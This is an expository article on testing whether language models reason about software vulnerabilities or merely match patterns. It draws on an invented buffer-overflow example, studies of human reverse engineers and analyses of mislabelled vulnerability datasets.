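# Testing whether language models reason about software vulnerabilities or match patterns

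## What it means to reason about a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program behave in ways its owners did not intend and that harm them. People first looked for these flaws by reading code, then built tools to do part of the work. Static analysers inspect code without running it, while fuzzers feed a running program large amounts of generated input and watch for crashes. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, including code, to predict how a text is likely to continue, and which can answer questions about code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies of these models as vulnerability detectors. Most of this work treats detection as classification, in which the model reads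 some code and labels it, in the simplest case as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

A verdict that code is vulnerable doesn't show whether the model worked out how an attacker's input reaches a flaw or only noticed that the code resembles earlier vulnerable code. A few lines of C code can illustrate the difference.

### One flaw and its fix

Here is an invented function that prints a visitor's badge:

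```c
void print_badge(const char *name) {
    char label[16];
    strcpy(label, name);
    send_to_printer(label);
}
```

The line after the opening sets aside a buffer called `label`, a stretch of memory with room for 16 characters. The next line copies the visitor's name into it. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, and `strcpy` keeps copying until it reaches that byte, regardless of the room left. A 15-letter name fits, with the zero byte in the sixteenth place, but a 40-letter name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of programming weaknesses, uses a nearly identical example and says the likely results are that the program crashes or runs code supplied by an attacker.

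The same function with a length check looks like this:

```c
void print_badge(const char *name) {
    char label[16];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(label)) return;
    strcpy(label, name);
    send_to_printer(label);
}
```

The added line measures the name and leaves the function early if the name will not fit. That line is the fix.

The *root cause* of a vulnerability is the operation and the missing or wrong condition that make the code vulnerable. Here it is the `strcpy` call with no check on the length of `name` before it. *Data flow* is the path a value takes through a program, from where it enters to where the program uses it. In this case, the name enters as the function's argument and ends up in `strcpy`. *Control flow* is the order in which statements run and the conditions under which they run. The fix leaves the path from `name` to `strcpy` in place but stops names that are too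 long from reaching the call.

The unchecked version is a vulnerability only if an attacker can influence the name. If the rest of the program only ever calls the function with "VISITOR", the copy always fits and is harmless. If the name comes from a web form, anyone can submit one that doesn't fit. MITRE likewise describes its own example as dangerous if an attacker can influence the text. *Exploitability* is whether an attacker can reach and trigger the flaw, given the checks and context around it. It often depends on facts outside the function that a model is shown.

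Two labelling schemes separate general mistakes from particular cases. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists kinds of weakness, and number 120 is the unchecked copy. CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each publicly known vulnerability in a specific product its own identifier. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one weakness in CWE can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities in CVE. The CVE definition, which NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) reproduces, also requires that exploiting the weakness exposes secrets, corrupts data or code, or stops a service. Kaniewski and colleagues report over 40,000 new CVE records in 2024, and researchers draw much of their test code from such records.

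### Ways of putting a model to work

The simplest test is to show a model some code and ask whether it is vulnerable. Many researchers also ask for a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Others first *fine-tune* a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples of one task, here functions with their correct labels. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning as a common way to turn a general model into a security specialist. They ask whether it teaches the model the root causes of vulnerabilities or only what vulnerable code looks like.

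An *agent* is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as reading files and running programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that calls the model repeatedly, passes its commands to the tools and feeds the results back. An agent given the badge function can find out where the name comes from, while a model that sees only the five lines has to make an assumption about it.

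### What the verdict depends on

*Vulnerability reasoning* means reaching a verdict that depends on the facts that make the code exploitable or safe. *Pattern matching* means reaching a verdict from features that often accompany vulnerabilities, whether or not they cause one in the code being judged. Both definitions are about which changes to the code would change the verdict.

Suppose the name on the badge comes from a web form. A model that reasons flags the unchecked version because a long name can reach `strcpy`, but not the checked version, where the check prevents that. A model that reacts to the word `strcpy` flags both. Both models are right about the unchecked version, so testing that version alone can't distinguish them.

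A slightly better pattern matcher is harder to catch. A model may have learned in training that `strcpy` with a `strlen` just above it is usually safe, and it would then get both versions right. Exposing it requires changing the facts while keeping the code's appearance almost the same. If the programmer had written `>` instead of `>=`, a name of exactly 16 letters would pass the check but need 17 bytes, and the overflow would return. The verdict should change with that one character, but a model that relies on a nearby `strlen` would still call the code safe. Renaming `label` to `buf`, however, doesn't affect the code's safety, so it shouldn't change the verdict.

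*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises an argument by Steenhoek and colleagues that detecting a vulnerability takes several steps of reasoning about what code means, such as relating a bounds check to the operation it protects. They argue that language models fail at this reasoning.

The difference is still one of degree. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) traced the computation inside a language model as it judged code, and found that the model relied mainly on components that respond to safeguards, with the absence of safeguards signaling a vulnerability. Such a model would probably judge both badge functions correctly, for a reason related to the root cause. Whether it would also catch the wrong `>` depends on how much those components respond to a check's content, rather than just its presence. Human experts also use familiar patterns to decide where to look.

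A model may also reason about one class of bug and match patterns on another. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) sorts fourteen CWE classes into "reasoning-dependent" and "pattern-matchable", and measures how far a halo cue, an impression that affects the whole judgement, shifts models' results on each. Every reasoning-dependent class shifted more than every pattern-matchable one, with averages ranging from 24.29 for division by zero to 5.00 for double free (releasing the same memory twice). The sorting is open to dispute, because it counts race conditions as pattern-matchable even though they depend on the timing of overlapping operations.

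A steady verdict doesn't mean a better grasp of the bug, either. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the root causes that ten models gave with the known ones. With a plain prompt, the models' root causes were wrong in 63.65% of outputs on out-of-bounds reads, which are on the pattern-matchable list, and in 55.83% on integer overflows, which are on the reasoning-dependent list. The integer overflow figure is based on only six CVEs. Telling the models which CWE class to look for made no difference on integer overflows but cut the error rate on null pointer bugs from 72.5% to 52%. So the same model can look much more or less capable depending on the bug class and the information in the prompt.

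### Right answer, right reason, unfamiliar code

People who ask whether a model "understands" vulnerabilities tend to treat three questions as one: whether it gives the right answer, whether it gives that answer for the right reason, and whether it would still do so on code unlike anything it has seen.

Right answers are easy to count, and for years researchers counted little else. But a model can correctly flag nearly every vulnerable function by calling nearly all code vulnerable, without identifying what is wrong with it. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions when given a plain prompt, but it both flagged the function and named the true root cause for under 10% of them.

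Lu and colleagues count a model as right for the right reason only if its verdict is correct and its explanation identifies the actual root cause. The ten models tested ranged up to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all are older than the leading models of December 2026. Of their 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong root cause.

In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined a function with an out-of-bounds read caused by a call to `strncpy`, a relative of `strcpy` that takes a maximum length. The model correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a call to `sprintf` and praised the `strncpy` call as good practice. Standard advice does recommend `strncpy` over `strcpy`, and MITRE gives the same advice but warns that programmers can still get the length wrong. The model seems to have judged the calls by reputation, treating `strncpy` as safe and `sprintf` as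 risky. A developer who followed its explanation would have changed the `sprintf` call and left the bug in place.

A model can also analyze code correctly and still give the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues read 400 explanations by hand and found 14 in which the model's analysis was sound but it called a repaired function vulnerable. These cases count as ordinary failures when only the final answers are scored.

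In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) argue that a model which relies only on patterns from its training tends to generalise poorly when the structure or meaning of code varies, and they concluded that the eleven models they tested did rely on such patterns. But success on unfamiliar code does not prove reasoning. Much new code repeats old mistakes, so a model that flags every unchecked `strcpy` in a project it has never seen will sometimes be right.

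### Behaviour and internals

Nearly all the evidence on these questions is behavioural. It consists of the model's answers, its explanations and, for an agent, its actions, such as which files it opened and which programs it ran. The alternative is to examine the numbers inside the model while it works, as *Dissecting the Black Box* did, and trace which parts of the computation lead to the answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models, and someone still has to interpret what each part does.

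The two kinds of evidence can disagree. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. They found features inside the model that calculated the sum, alongside others that worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method was valid, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done. Likewise, a model's explanation of a buffer overflow may or may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Such explanations shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because the steps a model writes down can affect its conclusion, as the same paper notes.

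A model's explanation can also be good evidence that its reasoning did not rest on the relevant facts. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which a model based its reasoning on an outdated comment that did not match what the code did.

One correct answer to a yes-or-no question can't show whether a model reasoned about a vulnerability, because very different systems can produce the same output from the same input. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls this problem underdetermination. A model would call the unchecked badge function vulnerable if it had traced the name to the copy, but also if it flagged any use of `strcpy`, flagged every function, or had seen this function before with its label. Testing the model on versions of the function for which these explanations predict different answers can rule some of them out.

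### Why it matters

Security teams want to know how well a model will perform on code that nobody has examined yet, and test scores are much of their evidence. If a model earns its scores by recognising familiar-looking bugs, the scores overstate how well it will perform on bugs that look different. Models have found previously unknown vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how far that success generalises.

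The other reason is that people who act on bug reports need to be able to trust them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that invented AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but that AI systems were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Two weeks later, an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one came with a patch that would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw the report warned about.

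These results are very different from those of a model that merely reacts to `strcpy`, because 41 of the 45 cases involved a real defect. The errors were mostly in judging exploitability, and part of that failure depends on where a project sets its threshold for a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its threshold, and Stenberg adds that human reporters misjudge it too.

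## How human experts find bugs

Human experts rely on patterns too. Researchers who have watched them work say that they recognise something familiar, guess what it means and then check the guess. The most detailed studies are of *reverse engineers*, who work out what a program does from its compiled form, usually without the source code or help from its developers. Some look for vulnerabilities, while others study malware.

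### Guesses and tests

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, watched 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Eleven looked for vulnerabilities in their work, four analysed malware and one did both. They reopened their tools and repeated the steps of a recent job while an interviewer with six years in the same profession asked them to explain their decisions. Three people whose own work was confidential demonstrated on practice programs instead.

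Votipka and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three phases. During the *overview*, reverse engineers find out roughly what the program contains. Fifteen of the 16 listed its text strings and its API calls, which are requests for named services from the operating system or a library, and seven ran the program to see how it behaved. During *sub-component scanning*, they skim the parts that look promising and form more specific guesses. During *focused experimentation*, they test those guesses. They then return to scanning with new questions from the results, and repeat these two phases until they find what they were looking for.

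While scanning code, experts look for *beacons*, familiar features that let them guess at once what a piece of code does. One malware analyst noticed the addresses of three well-known websites, then calls that tried to connect to each, then a line that returned a value if a connection had worked. The analyst had seen this arrangement before and concluded that the program was checking whether the computer was online. Beacons can also be constants, variable names or the shape of the control flow.

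Thirteen participants tested their guesses by running the program under conditions they chose. Most of them used a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. Nine ran the program to see whether a user's input reached an unsafe function. Nine also read code line by line, but only where it was simple or where running it would have taken a lot of setup. The researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

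Votipka and colleagues illustrate what they mean by a hypothesis with an example that fits the badge function from the previous section. A reverse engineer sees a call to `strcpy`, suspects a buffer overflow, and checks whether input of unlimited length can reach the call. Both versions of the badge function would raise that suspicion, and an expert could tell them apart only by making the check.

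One of the vulnerability hunters did something very similar to that illustrative example. This participant wanted to know whether a program would ever read a variable before storing anything in it. The main function set aside memory for the variable, called a second function that was supposed to fill it in, and then read it. The second function had four routes, two of which stored a value. The other two stored nothing, which would look like a bug to anyone reading that function alone. But both of those routes returned −1, which made the main function exit before reading the variable. The main function's handling of −1 therefore ruled out the suspected vulnerability.

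### Untidy in practice

Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad, in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, dispute the idea that analysts work in clear phases. They gave 12 analysts from one large company the same small program and up to two hours to find a planted flaw, which let a user unlock a device without a valid password. The analysts could read the program but not run it, and they thought aloud. They switched constantly between gathering information, planning, guessing and checking, and often went back over things they had already covered. The researchers found no common sequence.

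Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. People who retrace a finished job find it harder to recall the steps that led nowhere, as Nyre-Yu and colleagues point out, so their accounts are likely to be neater than the work was. Both teams saw experts form hypotheses and test them. The evidence that experts follow the phases in order is weaker, so we shouldn't expect a model to go through them one after another.

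Experts also don't necessarily test every guess. Nyre-Yu and colleagues counted 263 points at which an analyst proposed a hypothesis, but only 145 at which one tested a hypothesis or assessed a piece of information. The ban on running the program may explain some of the gap, because 11 of the 12 analysts said they would have run it to answer certain questions. They may also have done some tests in their heads without saying so.

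Only four of the 12 analysts found the flaw. The four analysts with more than ten years' experience all missed it, although three of them had never used reverse engineering to look for vulnerabilities. Two hours is also a short time for this work, and nearly all the analysts said they were somewhat unfamiliar with the tool they had to use. Still, the result is a reminder that missing a bug does not show that a person or a model can't reason about bugs.

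An earlier paper, *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations* (Bryant, 2012), describes reverse engineering as *sensemaking*, in which a person sets a goal, makes a plan, gathers and interprets information, and builds a mental picture of the program. The person uses this picture to form hypotheses, which help them decide where to look next. Bryant developed this theory partly by watching four people try to work out how a practice program checked serial numbers.

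Two of the four formed a hypothesis from something they recognised, but only one had a way to check it. That person read in the documentation that a function returns the text a user has typed, restarted the program, and confirmed that the text appeared in memory where it should. They guessed that it was the serial number and used it to find the code that processed it. The other person wandered into a Windows system function, apparently without noticing. They saw some text about user profiles there, took it to mean that the program was reading a serial number from a user's profile, and spent most of the session studying code unrelated to the task.

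The evidence behind the theory is thin. The four participants averaged only a year and a half of reverse engineering experience, and none finished the task in time. Bryant analysed the recorded speech of only two, because a computer error destroyed one recording and he judged another uninformative. But other researchers have since seen much the same behaviour, even in hardware. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) studied eight trained students and one expert analysing a chip design, and described how they picked out candidate components and then verified them.

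### Where the guesses come from

Psychologists studied expert recognition long before anyone studied reverse engineers, and their classic example is chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could rebuild much more of a position from a real game than a beginner, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as one unit, called a *chunk*, and don't have better memories in general.

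Programmers seem to read familiar code in chunks. Someone who knows C will read `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)` as "do this n times", without considering each symbol. This saves effort but may make bugs easier to miss. A reader who takes in "length check, then copy" as one unit may not notice that the check uses `>` where it should use `>=`.

Gary Klein's theory of *recognition-primed decision making* applies a similar idea to decisions. In this theory, experts recognise parts of a situation from earlier ones and use that experience to judge quickly what is going on. Klein and others have found this in firefighters, military officers, medical staff and software developers. Votipka and colleagues drew on the theory when they designed their interviews, and their findings fit it well, with 15 of their 16 participants forming hypotheses by noticing similarities to earlier work. Votipka and other colleagues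 had also found that experts rely heavily on past experience in a broader set of interviews in 2018, with 25 software testers and white-hat hackers (people who look for vulnerabilities to get them fixed).

In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The testers often said that intuition guided them and, when asked, attributed it to experience. "I search for vulnerabilities that I have seen and exploited before," one said. They also had prejudices. Several regarded the use of the programming language PHP as a promising sign of vulnerabilities, and some thought that certain features, such as file uploads, were very hard to build securely.

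Such habits can reinforce themselves. Happe and Cito warn that testers may find vulnerabilities where they usually look and never learn about those they miss elsewhere. An expert's sense of what vulnerable code looks like is therefore skewed toward the places they usually search, and any data set built from reported bugs must be skewed in a similar way.

### Knowing what to skip

Experts also use recognition to decide what to ignore. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues suspected that this matters more than reading speed, and compared experts to chess masters who consider only a handful of good moves. Their paper, *RE-Mind*, tested the idea on 33 experts and 39 novices. Each person had to work out what input would make each of two small programs print a success message. The screen showed one *basic block* (a short run of instructions with no branches in the middle) at a time and blurred the rest,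 so the researchers could record how long each person looked at each block.

The two programs had 155 blocks in total, 94 of which mattered to the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 blocks, while the median novice skipped only six. Experts dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, and novices dismissed 7% that way. Novices kept returning to code they had already seen, averaging 4,326 block visits compared with 1,368 for experts.

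These differences are less impressive than they look, because Mantovani and colleagues defined expertise partly by speed. The slowest participant who said they did reverse engineering often or usually took 172 minutes, and the researchers counted everyone faster than that as an expert. People who skip code tend to finish sooner, so this rule would count them as experts whatever their background. The researchers also say that more focused experiments are needed to show that pattern recognition is what lets experts skip code. And the task was to understand a program, not to find a flaw in it.

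Exploiting a vulnerability takes more than access to the relevant knowledge. *I'm trying to learn…and I'm shooting myself in the foot* (2025) describes interviews with 37 beginners who tried to exploit 51 vulnerable practice programs. They could search for answers, but had trouble applying what they found to the program in front of them.

### When code looks unfamiliar

If experts depend on familiar patterns, unfamiliar-looking code should cause them trouble, much as random positions did for chess masters. Soloway and Ehrlich tested this in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984). They proposed that expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge. *Programming plans* are stock code fragments for common tasks, such as keeping a running total. *Rules of discourse* are conventions for writing and combining those fragments, such as naming a variable for what it holds.

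A program can break these conventions and still work. For example, a loop might find the smallest number in a list but store it in a variable called `max`. The name doesn't affect how the program runs, and it wouldn't mislead a reader who worked through the code purely by logic. In two experiments, Soloway and Ehrlich found that programs that broke the conventions disrupted experienced programmers' understanding. Other researchers have found that developers struggle when variable names are replaced with meaningless ones.

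Reverse engineers regularly face this problem because compiled programs often contain no variable names. Votipka and colleagues found that they use other clues instead, such as the shape of the control flow and the traces that a compiler leaves in its output. Fourteen of the 16 reverse engineers in the study also renamed variables as they worked out what each one was for. When nothing reminded them of earlier work, they formed hypotheses by running the program or examining the code in depth, which took more effort.

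Mantovani and colleagues' results also suggest that experience makes unfamiliar code less of an obstacle. They identified 20 blocks on which several novices, but not experts, spent an unusual amount of time. Six contained uncommon instructions, and seven required keeping track of how the program had arranged data in memory. Most of the 20 blocks were very short, so length doesn't explain the extra time.

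Experience may well help with uncommon instructions but hurt with misleading conventions, though. An expert who has seen an instruction before knows what it does, but the same expert expects a variable called `max` to hold a maximum and can misread code where it holds a minimum.

A model that does worse after someone changes the variable names shares a weakness with human programmers, so the drop alone doesn't prove that it can't reason. It does show that the names were affecting the model's verdicts, which they shouldn't. How experts would do on the same test is unknown, because none of these researchers asked them to judge the same vulnerability in both conventional and unconventional code.

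### Being told to look

People can also know about a type of vulnerability and miss it because they are thinking about something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of Java code that handled user registration. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

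One group got no special instructions, and a second group heard that the researchers were interested in security. Two further groups got the same security instruction along with a checklist. This is how the first two groups did:

| Vulnerability | No mention of security (33 reviewers) | Told to focus on security (41 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in the error log | 1 found it (3%) | 19 found it (46%) |
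| Use of MD5 | 7 found it (21%) | 25 found it (61%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The detection rate for both vulnerabilities together rose a little over fourfold, from 12% to 54%, which is still a very large effect for one instruction. The checklists made no significant further difference, even though one of them had only seven items, all relevant to the code.

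The reviewers' explanations again show the role of recognition. The only person in the uninstructed group to notice the passwords in the log worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about that mistake. Many of those who spotted MD5 already knew it was insecure, and one reported noticing it immediately. Uninstructed reviewers who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge, but others said they had been concentrating on things like the structure of the code.

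Researchers who test models usually ask directly whether some code is vulnerable, so the models already have the instruction that made such a difference to people. A fair comparison would have to ask human reviewers the same question. In the experiment, every reviewer saw code with the same two vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from the detection rates whether the instruction also made people suspicious of safe code.

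### From a familiar pattern to a verdict

If experts get their hypotheses from patterns, a model's use of patterns can't count as evidence that it isn't reasoning. But a verdict that depends on a hypothesis the model hasn't tested does count as evidence.

The last condition matters because experts don't test everything. One participant whom Votipka and colleagues watched was examining a practice program built around a card game. While reading a function line by line, the participant noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, concluded that it handled a deck of cards, and moved on without checking further. Another participant was analysing malware and recognised what looked like Blowfish, a published encryption method. This person downloaded a public version of Blowfish, compared its structure with the malware's code, and ran both on a file of zeros to find out whether the malware used the standard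 method or a modified one.

Both had probably recognised the code correctly. But a small change to the encryption method could make the analyst's conclusions useless while the code still looked like Blowfish. Vulnerabilities also usually come from small differences that leave the code looking familiar, as in the two versions of the badge function.

Penetration testers face the same uncertainty. Happe and Cito found that testers work out how a system should behave, look for places where it behaves differently, and then check whether an attacker could exploit the difference. If a malicious request returns an error, the tester has a reason to investigate further. There may be a vulnerability, but the system may also have correctly rejected the request or have a fault that is of no use to an attacker.

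In the previous section's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated `sprintf` as risky and `strncpy` as safe, a preconception that a human tester might also start with. Its mistake was to base its explanation on the functions' reputations instead of checking the length passed to `strncpy`, which would have shown where the bug was.

### Signs a model could show

The studies of experts suggest what to look for in a model, but they are a limited basis for a standard. Most of the samples are small, and several of the studies rely on participants' accounts of their own thinking, which may be incomplete or wrong. Reverse engineering is also only one way of finding bugs. Developers who review source code usually have meaningful names and documentation, and may be able to ask the author what a function is for.

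A model may also reason well without working like a person. Experts skip code partly because their time and memory are limited. One participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues could usually keep track of two operations mentally, and wrote things down if there were more. Reading every line of a program doesn't mean a model is reasoning worse, and a model may test a hypothesis without writing it down. The absence of one of the signs below is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning.

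Signs of reasoning are more convincing when the model's verdict changes with the relevant facts and only with them. A model's statement that it will check whether input reaches a call is weaker evidence, because the model can write this and then give the verdict it would have given anyway.

| What experts do | Who describes it | What a model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a familiar feature as a reason to investigate | Votipka and colleagues; Happe and Cito | Identify a suspicious operation, then establish the facts about it before giving a verdict |
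| Check whether a user's input can reach an unsafe operation | Votipka and colleagues | Trace the value from where it enters to where the program uses it, and change the verdict if an edit blocks the path |
| Give up a hypothesis that the facts contradict | Votipka and colleagues | Withdraw a suspicion and name the check or return value that rules it out |
| Look in other functions for the missing facts | Votipka and colleagues | Open the calling code, or state what it is assuming about that code |
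| Run the program to settle a question | Votipka and colleagues | Choose an input that would give a different result if the hypothesis were wrong, and accept the result |
| Use each finding to decide where to look next | Bryant; Nyre-Yu and colleagues | Take steps that depend on earlier results, including going back after a dead end |
| Compare what a system does with what it should do | Happe and Cito | State the expected behaviour and an input for which the program behaves differently |
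| Ignore code that has no bearing on the task | Mantovani and colleagues | Keep the same verdict when someone adds irrelevant code |
| Analyse more closely when nothing looks familiar | Votipka and colleagues | Reach the same verdict when the names are meaningless, even if it takes more steps |
| Find more vulnerabilities when told to look for them | Braz and colleagues | Find more real vulnerabilities when asked about security, without flagging more safe code |

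## Choosing test code that cannot be answered by shortcuts

An evaluator first has to choose code for the model to judge and know the right answer for each piece. A *shortcut* is a feature of the test data that lets a model predict the right answer without analysing the flaw. If all the vulnerable functions in a test came from one project and all the safe ones from another, a model could get full marks by recognising each project's style. If the answer key contains mistakes, a model that analyses the code correctly loses marks.

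### Where test code comes from

Most of the test code comes from the history of open-source projects. Researchers look for commits (saved sets of changes) that fixed a vulnerability, take the functions those commits changed, and label the earlier versions vulnerable. Big-Vul, a widely used dataset, followed links from CVE records to the fixes. Devign, another dataset, searched commit messages for security-related words and then filtered the results by hand. A third, D2A, ran a static analyser before and after bug fixes and labelled code vulnerable if a warning about it disappeared.

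Another source is synthetic code. Juliet is a large collection of small programs intended for testing security tools. The programs are generated from known vulnerable patterns, and each has a flawed and a corrected version.

Researchers can also use bugs that someone has reproduced by running the program. The ARVO dataset contains vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects, in a form that others can run. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, pooled 5,705 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, of which 1,541 came from bugs reproduced in this way. The labels on the other 4,164 rested on the assumption that any function a fix changed had been vulnerable.

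A reproduced crash is good evidence that a program has a flaw, but someone still has to work out which function contains the flaw. Reproduced bugs are also a skewed sample. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, and a missing permission check usually doesn't cause one, so a model could do well on such a set and still be poor at finding whole classes of vulnerability.

### Wrong labels

In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) examined 70 samples from each of four datasets and found that 20% to 71% of the "vulnerable" labels in the three real-world datasets were wrong. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets, and found that only 151 were vulnerable.

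| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Croft and colleagues | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Risse and colleagues | Functions without a near-copy in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 90% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 39% | 83% |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | – |
| D2A | 29% | – | 2% |
| Juliet | 100% | – | 16% |

The most common cause of wrong labels is that developers change other functions in the same commit as a fix. Suppose a developer repaired the badge function by adding an argument for the length of the name. Every function that calls it would have to change too, and a dataset built from fixes would label all of them vulnerable. Changes of this kind account for 38% to 66% of the wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found, depending on the dataset. In other mislabeled functions, the commit had only tidied the layout or comments.

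Sometimes the commit wasn't a security fix. Croft and colleagues found that the keyword search behind D2A often flagged harmless commits because they contained words like "memory". Starting from a CVE record helps, but similar commits can still mislead. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) gives an example from Pomm, a PHP project where attackers could insert their own commands into a database query. The fix escapes special characters in one file, but another commit, unrelated to the flaw, makes a similar-looking change in a different file.

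The two teams' figures for Devign are far apart. The more convincing of the two explanations Risse and colleagues give is that the teams used different standards. Croft and colleagues accepted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable one, and they accepted the label in doubtful cases, while Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the problem. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "vulnerable function" means, and a model can't be expected to guess which meaning the labellers used. Risse and colleagues also suggest that Croft and colleagues counted safe functions, but according to the earlier paper, Croft and colleagues checked only the vulnerable labels.

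"Safe" labels are even less reliable, because they usually mean only that nobody has reported a problem. Croft and colleagues found functions in Big-Vul that are labeled safe in one entry and vulnerable in another, because someone later discovered the bug.

Juliet avoids wrong labels, but most of its functions are near-copies of others, so a model fine-tuned on one part of it has already seen much of the rest. Croft and colleagues tested the effect of such copies on LineVul, a small model built for vulnerability detection, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When they removed test functions that had near-copies in the training data, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.81 on Juliet and from 0.77 to 0.14 on D2A, but hardly changed on Big-Vul.

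A quarter of Juliet's functions also have an exact copy with the opposite label. Some are helper functions that write to a buffer without checking anything, and they appear in both the flawed and the corrected programs. They are dangerous only when their caller passes in certain values.

### Functions that nobody could judge alone

Real code presents the same difficulty. Risse and colleagues found that a reader could not establish the vulnerability from the function alone for any of their 151 truly vulnerable functions. In most cases, the reader also needed to know either what another function does or what values the arguments can have.

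For example, a function in TensorFlow Lite, which runs machine-learning models on small devices, divides by a number called `num_splits`, and the program crashes if that number is zero. Nothing in the function prevents this, but every caller might already rule out zero before calling it. The unchecked badge function has the same problem.

The researchers then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. Yet of the 81 papers they surveyed from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, 88% defined the task as judging a function on its own.

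A test that leaves out the facts needed to decide whether a function is vulnerable can still measure how well a model guesses. Risse and colleagues asked whether a reader could be sure of the answer, but a good reader can often make a sensible guess. For example, a function that copies text without checking its length is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks. Such a guess is pattern matching, though, and a right answer can't show that the model used facts it wasn't given.

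Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, gave models the missing code for 417 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In one of these, the program uses a yes-or-no value to record whether something is in use, when it needs to count the users. The function looks fine until the reader sees the value's type, which is declared in a different file. The models, mostly small ones, still scored close to chance, both on bugs confined to one function and on those that spanned several, so missing context wasn't the only reason they did poorly.

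Older studies had a cruder version of the problem. Their models could not read long functions in full, so the flaw was sometimes in a part that the model did not receive. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than 512 tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection it reviewed, eight had used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens.

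### Hints in the wording

If the functions don't contain enough information, high scores on them need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the number of times each word appears in a function. These counts don't show the order of the words, including whether a check came before or after a copy. Training and testing the classifier took half an hour on a laptop. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that get flagged. Out of 100, the classifier scored 86 on Big-Vul, where the best published system had 96, and 62 on Devign, where the best had 68.

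On DiverseVul it scored only 11 against 48, so that dataset may have fewer such hints. The results mean that a high score on Big-Vul or Devign is not evidence of reasoning, though they don't prove that the published systems relied on word counts.

Names and comments can be more obvious hints. In Juliet, the names of flawed functions typically contain "bad", and comments point out the "potential flaw". Real code has subtler hints, such as a call to a function named `safe_copy` or a comment about a past overflow. A model can base its verdict on these words, as the model in the first section based its reasoning on an outdated comment.

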